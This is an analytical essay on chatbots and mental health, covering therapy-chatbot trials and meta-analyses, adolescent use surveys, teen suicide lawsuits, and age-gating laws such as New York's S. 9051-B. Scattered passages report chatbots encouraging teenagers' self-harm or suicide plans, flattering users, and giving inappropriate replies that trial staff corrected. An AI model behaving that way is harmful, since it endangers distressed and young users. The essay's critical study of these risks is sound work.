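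After four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 6.13 points among Therabot users and by 2.63 points among people on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The benefit of Therabot was therefore about 3.5 points, since the waiting-list group's improvement was more than two-fifths of the Therabot group's. Anxiety and eating concerns also fell significantly more with Therabot. The widely reported reductions of 51% in depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image are changes among Therabot users over eight weeks, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway.

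The trial had no group treated by a human therapist, though Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compares its results to those of the best cognitive therapy delivered by one. A waiting list is an easier comparison, because people who expect treatment in two months may put off looking for other help, while people with a new app expect to feel better. Heinz and colleagues call for trials that make comparisons with another activity and with in-person therapy. Still, Dartmouth reports that almost 75% of the Therabot group were receiving no medication or other therapy, so for many of them the realistic alternative was probably no treatment.

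About 95% of the group used the app, for an average of six hours over 24 days. They rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients rate theirs with outpatient therapists. They used it more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night.

Jacobson monitored all the messages in the Therabot trial himself, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Users sent about 26,000 messages, so roughly one reply needed correction for every 2,000 messages. The 28 interventions come to more than one for every four users, although some people may have needed several. At that rate, a company with a million similar users would have to step in about 280,000 times over a similar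 period.

### Twenty-nine trials and a prediction interval

*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis that averages the results of 29 randomized trials with 5,686 adults who had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. It reports each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and negative numbers favour the chatbot. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's prediction intervals, assuming that the true effects follow a bell curve.

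| | Trials | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | Chance of no benefit in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, end of treatment | 27 | −0.55 | −0.70 to −0.40 | −1.23 to 0.13 | 5% |
| Anxiety, end of treatment | 25 | −0.26 | −0.37 to −0.14 | −0.67 to 0.15 | 10% |
| Depression, later follow-up | 9 | −0.32 | −0.55 to −0.09 | −0.93 to 0.29 | 13% |
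| Anxiety, later follow-up | 8 | −0.19 | −0.43 to 0.04 | −0.84 to 0.46 | 25% |

The confidence interval shows how precisely the trials pin down the average effect. The prediction interval shows where the true effect would probably lie in a new trial, with a different chatbot and different people. It is wider because chatbots work better in some settings than in others:

prediction interval = g ± t·√(τ² + SE²)

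Here SE is the standard error of the average, τ (tau) is the spread of true effects across trials, and t is a multiplier slightly above 2 when there are many trials. For depression at the end of treatment, the published intervals imply an SE of about 0.07 and a τ of about 0.32, so nearly all of the prediction interval's width comes from real differences between trials. A thousand more trials of the same kind would shrink the SE almost to zero, but the interval would still run from about −1.2 to 0.1.

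A clinic that adopts one of these chatbots can expect some benefit for depression, but the benefit could be very large or close to nothing. The interval includes zero, but on these figures only about one new setting in 20 would see harm or no benefit. The interval describes average effects in different settings, so it doesn't show how many individuals get worse.

Gong and colleagues also removed five outlying trials from the depression analysis. The average effect grew to −0.65 and the prediction interval no longer crossed zero (−1.10 to −0.21), which they take as evidence that the result is robust. This is weak evidence, because removing the trials whose results differ most from the rest will almost always make the others look more consistent. Someone choosing a chatbot cannot know in advance whether it will be one of the outliers.

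They rated the certainty of the evidence as low, and as very low for anxiety at follow-up. Participants scored their own symptoms and usually knew whether they had the chatbot, so hope or politeness could have exaggerated the benefit. But the four depression trials with the lowest risk of bias had the largest average effect (−0.78), which would be surprising if poor methods had produced the whole result.

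More than half of the trials tested chatbots that follow fixed rules and so can't improvise replies, whether good or dangerous. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their review provides little evidence about chatbots built on modern language models.

### The weaker case for anxiety

Yuan, Dong and colleagues published a smaller meta-analysis in November 2026, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, covering ten trials with 1,301 people. They also found a benefit for depression (−0.40, confidence interval −0.62 to −0.17), with a prediction interval that crossed zero (−1.15 to 0.34). For anxiety, the average effect in eight trials was close to zero (−0.03, −0.15 to 0.09), and this confidence interval barely overlaps the one Gong and colleagues report.

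Part of the disagreement could come from whom the trials recruited. Yuan and colleagues included a trial with new mothers in the United States and another with young adults in Malawi. Gong and colleagues criticize an earlier review for including the same two trials because, in their view, the participants had no symptoms at the start. People who are not anxious have little anxiety to lose, and these two trials supplied 55% of the participants in the anxiety analysis.

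However, leaving them out would not restore the larger effect. If the chatbots had no effect on anxiety in those two trials, the average in the other six would still be only about −0.06. With about 520 people left, the confidence interval would be roughly −0.24 to 0.11, which overlaps with the result from the larger review. The reviews also differ because Yuan and colleagues included only chatbots that use some form of AI, although just two of the ten generated their own replies. In the larger review, the effect on anxiety was −0.16 and not significant for AI-based chatbots, compared with −0.33 for rule-based ones. The two reviews' results are therefore closer than they first appear, and any benefit of AI-based chatbots for anxiety is probably small.

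*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review of 14 studies, also found consistent short-term gains for depression but mixed results for anxiety.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the content of the treatment explains the difference between the results for depression and anxiety. A common technique for depression is to plan and do rewarding activities, which a chatbot can easily encourage. Anxiety treatment often relies on exposure, in which patients gradually face what they fear until the fear subsides. Only one of the ten trials included exposure. A therapist who rides in a lift with a patient who fears lifts can see whether she is coping. A chatbot that reads only her messages may push her too far or let her avoid the lift. This explanation is reasonable, but a single exposure trial is not enough to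 test it properly.

### A therapy chatbot against ordinary ChatGPT

If the therapeutic design produces the benefit, a therapy chatbot should do better than a general-purpose assistant. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to use a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, use ChatGPT, or only fill in questionnaires. ChatMind used solution-focused therapy, in which the patient sets a goal and finds small steps towards it. The ChatGPT group had to talk to ChatGPT as if it were a therapy chatbot, about whatever was bothering them. Both chatbot groups had three weeks to complete nine sessions.

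| | ChatMind (44 people) | ChatGPT (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all nine sessions | 39% | 62% |
| Extra fall in PHQ-9 score, compared with questionnaires only | 2.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Extra fall in GAD-7 score | 2.0 points (not significant) | 1.4 points (not significant) |

Depression fell significantly more with either chatbot than without one. Kuta and colleagues put the smallest important change on the PHQ-9 at about 3.3 points. Neither chatbot reached that threshold, and Therabot's 3.5-point advantage only just exceeds it.

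The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any outcome, but this is not good evidence that they work equally well. Depression scores favoured ChatMind by an estimated 0.2 points, with an interval from 2.6 points in favour of ChatMind to 2.2 points in favour of ChatGPT. Either chatbot could therefore be better than the other by nearly as much as each seemed to help. Reliably detecting an advantage of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 800 people across the two chatbot groups.

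The comparison is also weak evidence about people who use ChatGPT for things like recipes and sometimes mention a bad day. Kuta and colleagues told participants to work on their problems, and recruited some of them through a well-being app from ChatMind's parent company. Most participants already had a favourable view of AI therapy. In the much larger French experiment, four weeks of personal conversations with AI left people slightly more depressed, and in the UK trial, a month of emotional conversations did not improve emotional health. The French result deserves more weight for the general public. People who want help and set out to solve a problem may respond differently, but the apparent benefit of ChatGPT could also come mostly from their expectations.

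The design of a therapy chatbot ought to matter because language models tend to agree with users, while therapists sometimes have to challenge their clients (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026, *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*). Someone who believes that a breakup proves nobody will ever love her, for example, needs more than sympathy. The paper's chatbot, overit, therefore uses a language model twice at each turn, once to write the reply and once to check whether the conversation has reached milestones such as identifying a harmful belief and questioning it.

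In a trial of 254 adults, a single chatbot conversation of about 20 minutes reduced breakup distress by 9.2 points after a week, compared with 3.7 points for people who only answered questionnaires. After a month the gap had narrowed, with reductions of 9.8 and 7.3 points, because the comparison group had continued to recover. The chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. Since the comparison group had no conversation, the trial cannot show whether challenging beliefs worked better than sympathy would have.

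Trials that change one feature of a chatbot at a time would settle such questions. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), 81 people used a generative AI version of the therapy chatbot Woebot and 79 used a scripted version. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which version. The same design could compare therapeutic with merely friendly instructions for a single language model.

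### Do people with worse symptoms benefit more?

People with severe depression have more room to improve, but may also lack the energy to do what a chatbot suggests. Yuan and colleagues compared three trials with clinical samples and six with milder symptoms. The effect on depression was −0.34 in the clinical trials and −0.23 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups were also not clearly separated by severity, since the clinical group included the new mothers who, according to Gong and colleagues, had no symptoms at the start.

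Gong and colleagues found that the average effect on anxiety was −0.41 in trials whose participants had "comorbid" symptoms and −0.15 in the rest (p = .008). "Comorbid" here meant having a further physical or psychological problem, such as headaches, diabetes, irritable bowel syndrome or attention difficulties, so the result does not mean that people with both depression and anxiety gained more. The average effect on depression was almost the same in both kinds of trial.

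The comparison is also between trials that differed in many ways besides their participants. In the smaller review, for example, the only trial with exposure exercises was also the only one that recruited people with irritable bowel syndrome. If trials like this one have better results, the treatment may be the reason. Gong and colleagues also ran about 20 such comparisons, and a p-value of .008 would not be significant after a strict correction for that many.

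These comparisons can depend on how a single trial is classified. Yuan and colleagues report that chatbots reduced depression much more in younger adults (−0.58) than in middle-aged ones (−0.17). But their count of trials implies that they put the Malawian trial in the middle-aged group, although its participants were 18 to 29. That trial was the largest and found almost no effect. Moving it to the younger group would bring both averages to about −0.25.

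For the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues paid 125 adults with at least mild symptoms to use a chatbot for about an hour a week for two weeks. The researchers work for Spring Health, which is developing the chatbot. On average, depression and anxiety each fell by about a third of a standard deviation, and people who started with worse symptoms improved more. The table converts the researchers' predictions into points on the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts.

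| Score at the start | Predicted fall in depression | Predicted fall in anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 12.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 17.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Graupensperger and colleagues conclude that initial severity "meaningfully moderated clinical change". But the study had no comparison group, so regression to the mean could produce the same pattern.

Even if a chatbot has no effect, people who start 5 points higher will on average fall by about 5·(1 − r) points more, where r is the correlation between the first and second scores. For anxiety, Gong and colleagues use a correlation of .67 between scores before and after treatment, which gives an extra fall of 1.65 points. In the pilot, people who started at 15 fell by only about 1.35 points more than people who started at 10, so regression to the mean could account for the whole difference.

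For depression their correlation is .85, which gives an extra fall of 0.75 points, a third of the 2.25 points in the pilot. The rest could be a real effect, or the correlation could have been lower in this study. Graupensperger and colleagues argue that the improvement is larger than untreated people usually show, but the Therabot waiting list suggests otherwise. Menzel and colleagues give the four-week fall with Therabot as 39%, so its users must have started at about 16. If people on the waiting list started at a similar level, they improved by 2.6 points without a chatbot, most of the 3.4 points that the pilot predicts for someone who starts at 15. They had four weeks to improve, compared with two in the pilot, but unlike the pilot's participants they were not paid to try a promising new app.

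Menzel and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomized comparison group. None of their preregistered moderators significantly changed the benefit of their breakup chatbot. These moderators included anxiety about close relationships, avoidance of closeness, time since the breakup and whether participants were still in touch with their former partner.

Initial distress was not a significant moderator either (p = .101), though the estimate was not small. The benefit averaged 5.4 points and changed by 0.17 points for each point of initial distress, or nearly 2 points per standard deviation. If Menzel and colleagues coded this result the same way as their result for age, more distressed people benefited less, the opposite of the pilot's pattern. The data are consistent with anything from no moderation to a change of about 4 points per standard deviation. The participants' relationships had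 ended 18 months earlier on average, and nearly a third of participants were in a new one, so this is weak evidence about people with severe depression.

Researchers can also test traits other than the outcome itself as moderators, which makes regression to the mean less of a problem. In one of the 29 trials in the larger review, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Chinese university students a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy and tested whether financial stress moderated its effect on depression and loneliness. Financial stress may matter because a chatbot can help a student rethink a gloomy belief about an exam but can't fix a shortage of money.

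### From supervised trials to unsupervised use

These trials often exclude the people most likely to be harmed. Heinz and colleagues planned to exclude anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Graupensperger and colleagues excluded people who reported any suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks, as well as people with serious mental illness and those already in therapy. Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment. A good average result among the remaining participants is not evidence that a chatbot is safe for someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. Ordinary chatbots do not screen out such people before the first conversation.

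Supervision matters for the same reason. Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot with a team of clinicians ready to call a user or correct a reply. In the Spring Health pilot, software flagged 8% of participants, and a clinician read each flagged conversation within two hours. None of those alerts needed a phone call, which is reassuring, but the participants had no recent suicidal thoughts. Staff did have to step in during the Therabot trial, and nobody knows what would have happened to those users otherwise. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that generative AI can become dangerous to people in a mental health crisis if no clinician oversees it.

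Dropout can hide harm even in a careful trial. On average, 22% of participants left the trials in the larger review, and 16 of the 29 trials analysed only those who finished. Suppose that 78 of 100 users stay and improve by 4 points, while the other 22 get worse by 2 points and leave. A trial that analysed only those who stayed would report an average improvement of 4 points, but the average across all 100 users would be 2.7. In the comparison with ChatGPT, the paper gives two counts of how many of the 147 participants answered the final survey, 92 and 71. In the breakup trial, a third of participants were missing after a week. Dropout there was similar in both groups, but the reasons may have differed, since people can leave a questionnaire group because they are bored and a chatbot group because the conversation upset them.

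The trials report little about harm, even for participants who don't drop out. Gong and colleagues analysed symptoms, engagement and satisfaction, but not adverse events. Kuta and colleagues state in one sentence that nobody reported any. When an event happens to none of n people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so even perfect records showing no serious harm among their 104 chatbot users would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 users. The 29 trials in the larger review had 5,686 participants in total, including those in the comparison groups, so they could barely have ruled out that rate even if every trial had recorded harm carefully. The Woebot trial was designed to study safety, but it lasted two weeks and had no follow-up.

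Researchers could learn more from existing data by reporting how many people in each group got worse, as Luettgau and colleagues did. They could count, for example, people whose PHQ-9 scores rose by at least 5 points between the start and end of the study. If 6% of chatbot users and 10% of people on the waiting list got that much worse, the chatbot probably prevented more deterioration than it caused. If the rates were equal but most chatbot users improved, the chatbot may have harmed some of the rest.

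## Adolescents and age limits on companion chatbots

The trials described so far recruited adults or university students, yet many of the new laws on companion chatbots protect only people under 18. Evidence about minors is much thinner. In their September 2026 review, Nagata and colleagues found mostly one-time surveys, and for depression and anxiety they relied largely on studies of adults. They cite no randomized trial of how chatbots sold to the general public affect minors' mental health. Without such a trial, it is hard to know whether these chatbots make the average teenager better or worse off, let alone whether they harm teenagers more than they harm adults.

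The closest research to such a trial in the review is on risk-taking. Adolescents took more risks when a virtual character encouraged them and fewer when it discouraged them. This suggests that a chatbot's words can influence teenagers for better or worse, but Nagata and colleagues report no comparison with adults, who might respond the same way.

### Teenagers who ask chatbots for support

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The figure was 24.1% among 18- to 21-year-olds, which implies about 16% among minors. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Hopelab's *Risks using AI for emotional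 support* reports that about 20% of 13- to 22-year-olds seek mental health help from AI in 2026.

Most of these young people do not rely heavily on chatbots. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, about one in 12 respondents asked for such advice at least once a month. Of those who had ever asked, 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, although the researchers note that flattery by the chatbots could partly explain this rating. Only 16% had told a trusted adult that they used a chatbot this way, and 63% had told nobody.

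Young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to have also asked a chatbot about it. For them, the chatbot apparently supplemented medical help. But the published percentages imply that about 70% of those who had asked a chatbot had not discussed their mental health with a doctor in the past six months, although many of them may not have needed to.

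In Denmark, Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt surveyed 1,599 students at 15 high schools to find out whether lonely teenagers were turning to chatbots for company. Students who had social conversations with chatbots were lonelier and felt less supported by other people. In PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void*, Herbener cautions that the survey does not show that chatbots contributed to these differences. As in the surveys of adults, the same pattern could arise if lonelier people were more likely to seek out chatbots.

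Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes a survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. According to Nagata and colleagues, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported both more often than older ones.

These figures are alarming, but the researchers did not see what the chatbots wrote, and some teenagers may have been describing a character in a story. The age difference suggests that younger users may be at more risk, but it could also arise because they use chatbots differently. Maheux (2026) found sexual, romantic and violent themes especially among younger users. Even if 13-year-olds receive dangerous replies more often than 17-year-olds, that alone doesn't show that the same reply would hurt them more.

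### Two school terms in China

The main longitudinal evidence on adolescents comes from *AI Technology panic* (2024), in which Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese students, aged 13 on average, in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. The students completed the PHQ-9 for depression, the GAD-7 for anxiety and a five-statement scale of AI dependence adapted from smartphone addiction scales. One statement was "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence".

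The table gives the results of a cross-lagged analysis, which also adjusted for gender, age and how well off students considered their families.

| Spring | Autumn | Standardized coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Dependence on AI | 0.104 |
| Anxiety | Dependence on AI | 0.078 |
| Dependence on AI | Depression | 0.018 (not significant) |
| Dependence on AI | Anxiety | 0.018 (not significant) |

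Depressed and anxious students became somewhat more dependent on AI, but dependence had no detectable effect on later depression or anxiety. The null results are fairly precise. Their p-values imply 95% intervals from about −0.01 to 0.045, which include what Huang and colleagues call a small effect (0.03 to 0.07) but exclude a medium one. The results match Folk and Dunn's 12-month survey in one respect, since both give stronger evidence that distress leads to chatbot use than that chatbot use leads to distress.

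Huang and colleagues also asked why students used AI. Depressed students became more inclined to use it to escape their problems or avoid being alone, and less inclined to use it for entertainment or information. Using AI for escape or company predicted more dependence, but company accounted for only about 5% of the link between depression and later dependence, and escape for about 8%.

The researchers conclude that "excessive panic about AI dependence is currently unnecessary". That was a reasonable reading of their data, but it offers little reassurance about today's companion chatbots. They defined AI broadly, including voice assistants such as Siri. Their printed definition also mentions ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022 and Baidu released ERNIE Bot in 2023, so either the survey dates or the printed definition must be wrong. If the dates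 are right, most of the students had probably never talked to anything like Character.AI.

Their estimate that 17% of students were dependent in spring and 24% in autumn is also too high to take at face value. They counted students as dependent if they averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). If 2 meant "disagree", a student who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would have counted.

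About a quarter of the original participants did not return in autumn, and they differed slightly from the others in depression and anxiety. Huang and colleagues did not test whether dependence did more harm to students who were already depressed, and an average coefficient could hide such a difference.

Nagata and colleagues write that symptoms predict later AI use and dependence more consistently than use predicts worse symptoms. The only longitudinal study of adolescents they cite in support is this one, so their suggestion that chatbots "amplify underlying vulnerabilities" is plausible but still a hypothesis.

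### Deaths and lawsuits

Lawmakers have responded more to the deaths of several teenagers than to this research. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She also sued Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Juliana, a girl from Colorado, began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year, McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*. Adam Raine was 16 when he died in 2025, according to Hoodline (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that his family alleges he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT, and that a sponsor of New York's law cited his death as a reason to act.

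In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

Such cases cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, because many teenagers who die by suicide will have used a chatbot whether or not it played a part. In a Pew survey described in Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*, 64% of American teenagers had used one. The chatbot's messages are more informative than the fact that a teenager used it. Parents of two teenagers testified to the Senate that chatbots had encouraged their children's suicide plans, according to OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025). Chatbots should not encourage anyone's suicide plans, and companies don't need a trial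 to justify preventing it.

### Five age limits

Age gating means limiting access to a product or feature based on a user's stated, verified or estimated age. The table compares two company policies, two state laws and a federal bill.

| | Who is covered | What changes for minors | How age is established | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Its users under 18 | No open-ended chat with characters | The company's own estimate and outside age checks | Since November 2025 |
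| OpenAI | ChatGPT users it judges to be under 18 | Limits on sexual, romantic and violent role-play and other sensitive content | An estimate from account details and patterns of use, which adults can correct by verifying their age | Rollout began in January 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots whom the operator knows to be minors | Reminders every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and safeguards against sexually explicit material | No general age check | In force since January 2026 |
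| New York's S. 9051-B | Users of most chatbots, unless they have passed an age check | No "unsafe" features, in 12 categories | More than one method, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous | Signed in October 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Users of AI chatbots nationwide | No access to AI companions | Government ID or another reliable check, not just a stated birth date | Introduced in October 2025 |

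These measures differ most in what they still let minors use. Character.AI stopped minors from using its main product, and the GUARD Act would make other companies do the same with their companion chatbots. California's SB 243 leaves minors' conversations with chatbots mostly intact, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further law in September 2026. Under the new law, Levy reports, developers must work out how their chatbots could endanger children, document their efforts to remove those dangers and undergo an audit by an independent party.

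New York restricts how a chatbot may behave instead of banning minors from using one. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" to include any generative AI that people can converse with and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so general-purpose assistants are covered too. It exempts chatbots for customer service, internal business use, and research or technical help, provided that those offered to the public for these purposes cannot respond on other topics.

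The banned features include suggesting that the chatbot is human or has emotions, implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, flattering them, and offering personal opinions. A chatbot also may not encourage suicide, secrecy or isolation, or produce sexually explicit material. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

Fox Rothschild, a law firm, notes that most similar laws protect a user only when the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor. New York requires companies to establish that a user is not a known minor before offering the banned features. Companies can accept a user's word that he is a minor, but not that he is an adult, so an adult who refuses an age check must also get the restricted chatbot.

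Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures this year, 16 of which became law. In Congress, the GUARD Act competes with the SAFE KIDS Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). It also competes with a bill that would require parental safeguards and ban romantic conversations with children, which News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) covers.

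The House passed a children's online safety package in June, but its differences from Senate proposals left the outcome unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

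### Does youth itself raise the risk?

Age is a more practical basis for rules than distress. A person turns 18 on a known date, while depression comes and goes and people often hide it. To detect distress, a company usually has to analyse what people write about their feelings, but it can check their age without doing so.

Adolescence is also when many mental disorders begin. Nagata and colleagues cite a peak age of onset of 14.5 years and argue that teenagers' self-control is still developing while their emotional reactions are already strong. But higher rates of mental disorders among teenagers would not make age a moderator. A test of whether age is a moderator would need minors and adults who use the same chatbot in the same way, and comparison groups of both ages who don't use it.

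No study in the review by Nagata and colleagues makes that comparison. Perlis and colleagues found no significant link between daily AI use and depression among the youngest adults, which gives little reason to expect a sharp change at 18. An age limit of 18 would not protect young adults, who were the most likely to ask chatbots for mental health advice in the survey by McBain and colleagues.

Supporters of age limits can reply that they don't need to prove a difference in susceptibility. Societies let adults take risks that they don't let children take, because children are less able to judge those risks and did not choose the conditions they live in. When nobody knows how large a risk is, it seems fairer to let adults find out for themselves than to let 13-year-olds. I think a legislature should be able to keep sexual role-play away from children without a moderation trial.

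The case for stopping chatbots from encouraging suicide is as strong for adults as for teenagers, but New York's new law does not extend that ban to adults who have proved their age. The case for restricting warmth is weaker. In the UK trial, warm chatbots made adults more attached but did not change their average mental health over a month. If teenagers respond similarly, New York's ban on flattery and simulated relationships may reduce their attachment without making them less depressed. Reducing attachment could still be worthwhile, because it may cause harm that takes longer than a month to appear.

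### Mistaken ages

Any system that estimates age will treat some adults as minors and some minors as adults. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its system correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 10% of the adults (these rates are invented). The system would restrict 90,000 minors and 90,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors. Half of the restricted users would be adults, even though the system is right about 90% of all users, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

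If a company restricts users whenever it is unsure of their age, it will miss fewer minors but restrict more adults. Some of those adults can get the restriction lifted by proving their age, but a lonely man who uses a chatbot because he finds it hard to confide in anyone may be unwilling to send a photograph of his face.

Checking everyone's documents would reduce these errors but also reduce privacy. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of the New York bill, objects that the bill would impose age checks on all users. The final law partly addresses this objection by requiring companies to offer a method that either needs no government ID or keeps users anonymous to the company. Companies must also generally delete the information after the check.

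Some apps already set a minimum age of 18, but Scientific American reports that younger teenagers get around it easily. Nagata and colleagues therefore argue that regulation should go beyond age restrictions and include minimum safety standards, such as detecting crises and referring users to appropriate services.

### What teenagers would do without the chatbot

If a ban pushes teenagers towards worse products, it can increase harm even though many of them stop using chatbots. Let m be the share who move to an unregulated chatbot, and k the harm it does relative to the one they left. If the rest stop and come to no harm, the ban increases total harm when

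m·k > 1

If 40% of teenagers move to another chatbot, the new one would have to be more than 2.5 times as harmful for the ban to backfire. That is possible if they leave a company with some safeguards for one with none. Nobody has good estimates of the share who would move or the relative harm, and this calculation leaves out any benefit the original chatbot provided.

That benefit could matter most to teenagers without other help. McBain and colleagues cite a finding that four in ten teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services. Judging by the evidence from adults, though, a companion chatbot is a poor substitute, because it relieves loneliness only briefly and the relief does not seem to build up. A ban on companions would probably deprive the average teenager of little lasting benefit, but a sudden ban could be hard on the few who depend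 on one. Reddit users have expressed distress over withdrawn AI companions, although those users were not necessarily minors.

Therapy chatbots have better evidence behind them, at least in adults, but New York's law could make them hard to offer to minors. It bans the use of personal or mental health information from any previous session, or from more than 12 hours earlier. A therapy chatbot that asked a 16-year-old how last week's exercise had gone would apparently break this rule, as would a general-purpose assistant that responded more carefully because the same teenager had mentioned suicide the day before. The rule is sensibly meant to stop a chatbot from using a child's secrets to build a relationship, but the law contains no exception for safety or treatment. The attorney general can issue regulations, which might clarify how the rule applies.

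Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, raises a similar concern about the law's other categories. She told Levy that several are so broad that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might therefore make its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings with minors at all.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification and blanket bans and recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls would help families in which parents know what their children are doing. But most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody, and some have good reason not to tell their parents. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related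 affective dependence*, a survey of adolescents, found that those who had experienced more emotional abuse were more dependent on AI. A control that sends a child's conversations to an abusive parent could harm the child more than the chatbot does.

Restricting particular features for minors is easier to defend than banning minors from chatbots. Restrictions can remove sexual content and encouragement of self-harm while still letting teenagers talk to a chatbot at night. How well this works depends on whether the restricted chatbot still gives useful answers to a distressed 15-year-old.

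### How to find out whether age limits work

The effect of these limits on teenagers' mental health is still unknown, and New York's law doesn't start until January 2027. Researchers could study the law by following 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds, both in New York and in a state without such a law, before and after that date. If the restrictions help, the 17-year-olds in New York should improve relative to the other groups.

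A survey of all teenagers would probably miss the law's effect. About 16% of minors have asked chatbots for mental health advice. If the law improved their mental health by 0.1 standard deviations and did nothing for anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.016 standard deviations. Even a simple comparison of two equal groups would need more than 120,000 teenagers to detect that change reliably. If researchers recruited only teenagers who already used chatbots for support, they would need about 3,100, or several times more to compare changes across ages and states. They would have to identify these teenagers before the law takes effect, because the restrictions may change who uses chatbots for support.

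## Default behaviour and the detection of users at risk

Age limits do not protect distressed adults. To protect them, a company can change its chatbot's default behaviour, which applies to every user. It can also use risk gating, which changes or limits what the chatbot does when a user appears to be at risk. OpenAI does both with ChatGPT.

### How many ChatGPT users appear to be in danger

OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By October 2025 the company was looking for these signs, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common they were.

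| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week among a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, so the figures in the last column hold if the shares have not changed since 2025. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* estimated that 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania, based on the 800 million users ChatGPT had at the time. The rows can't be added together to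 give a total because some people show more than one sign.

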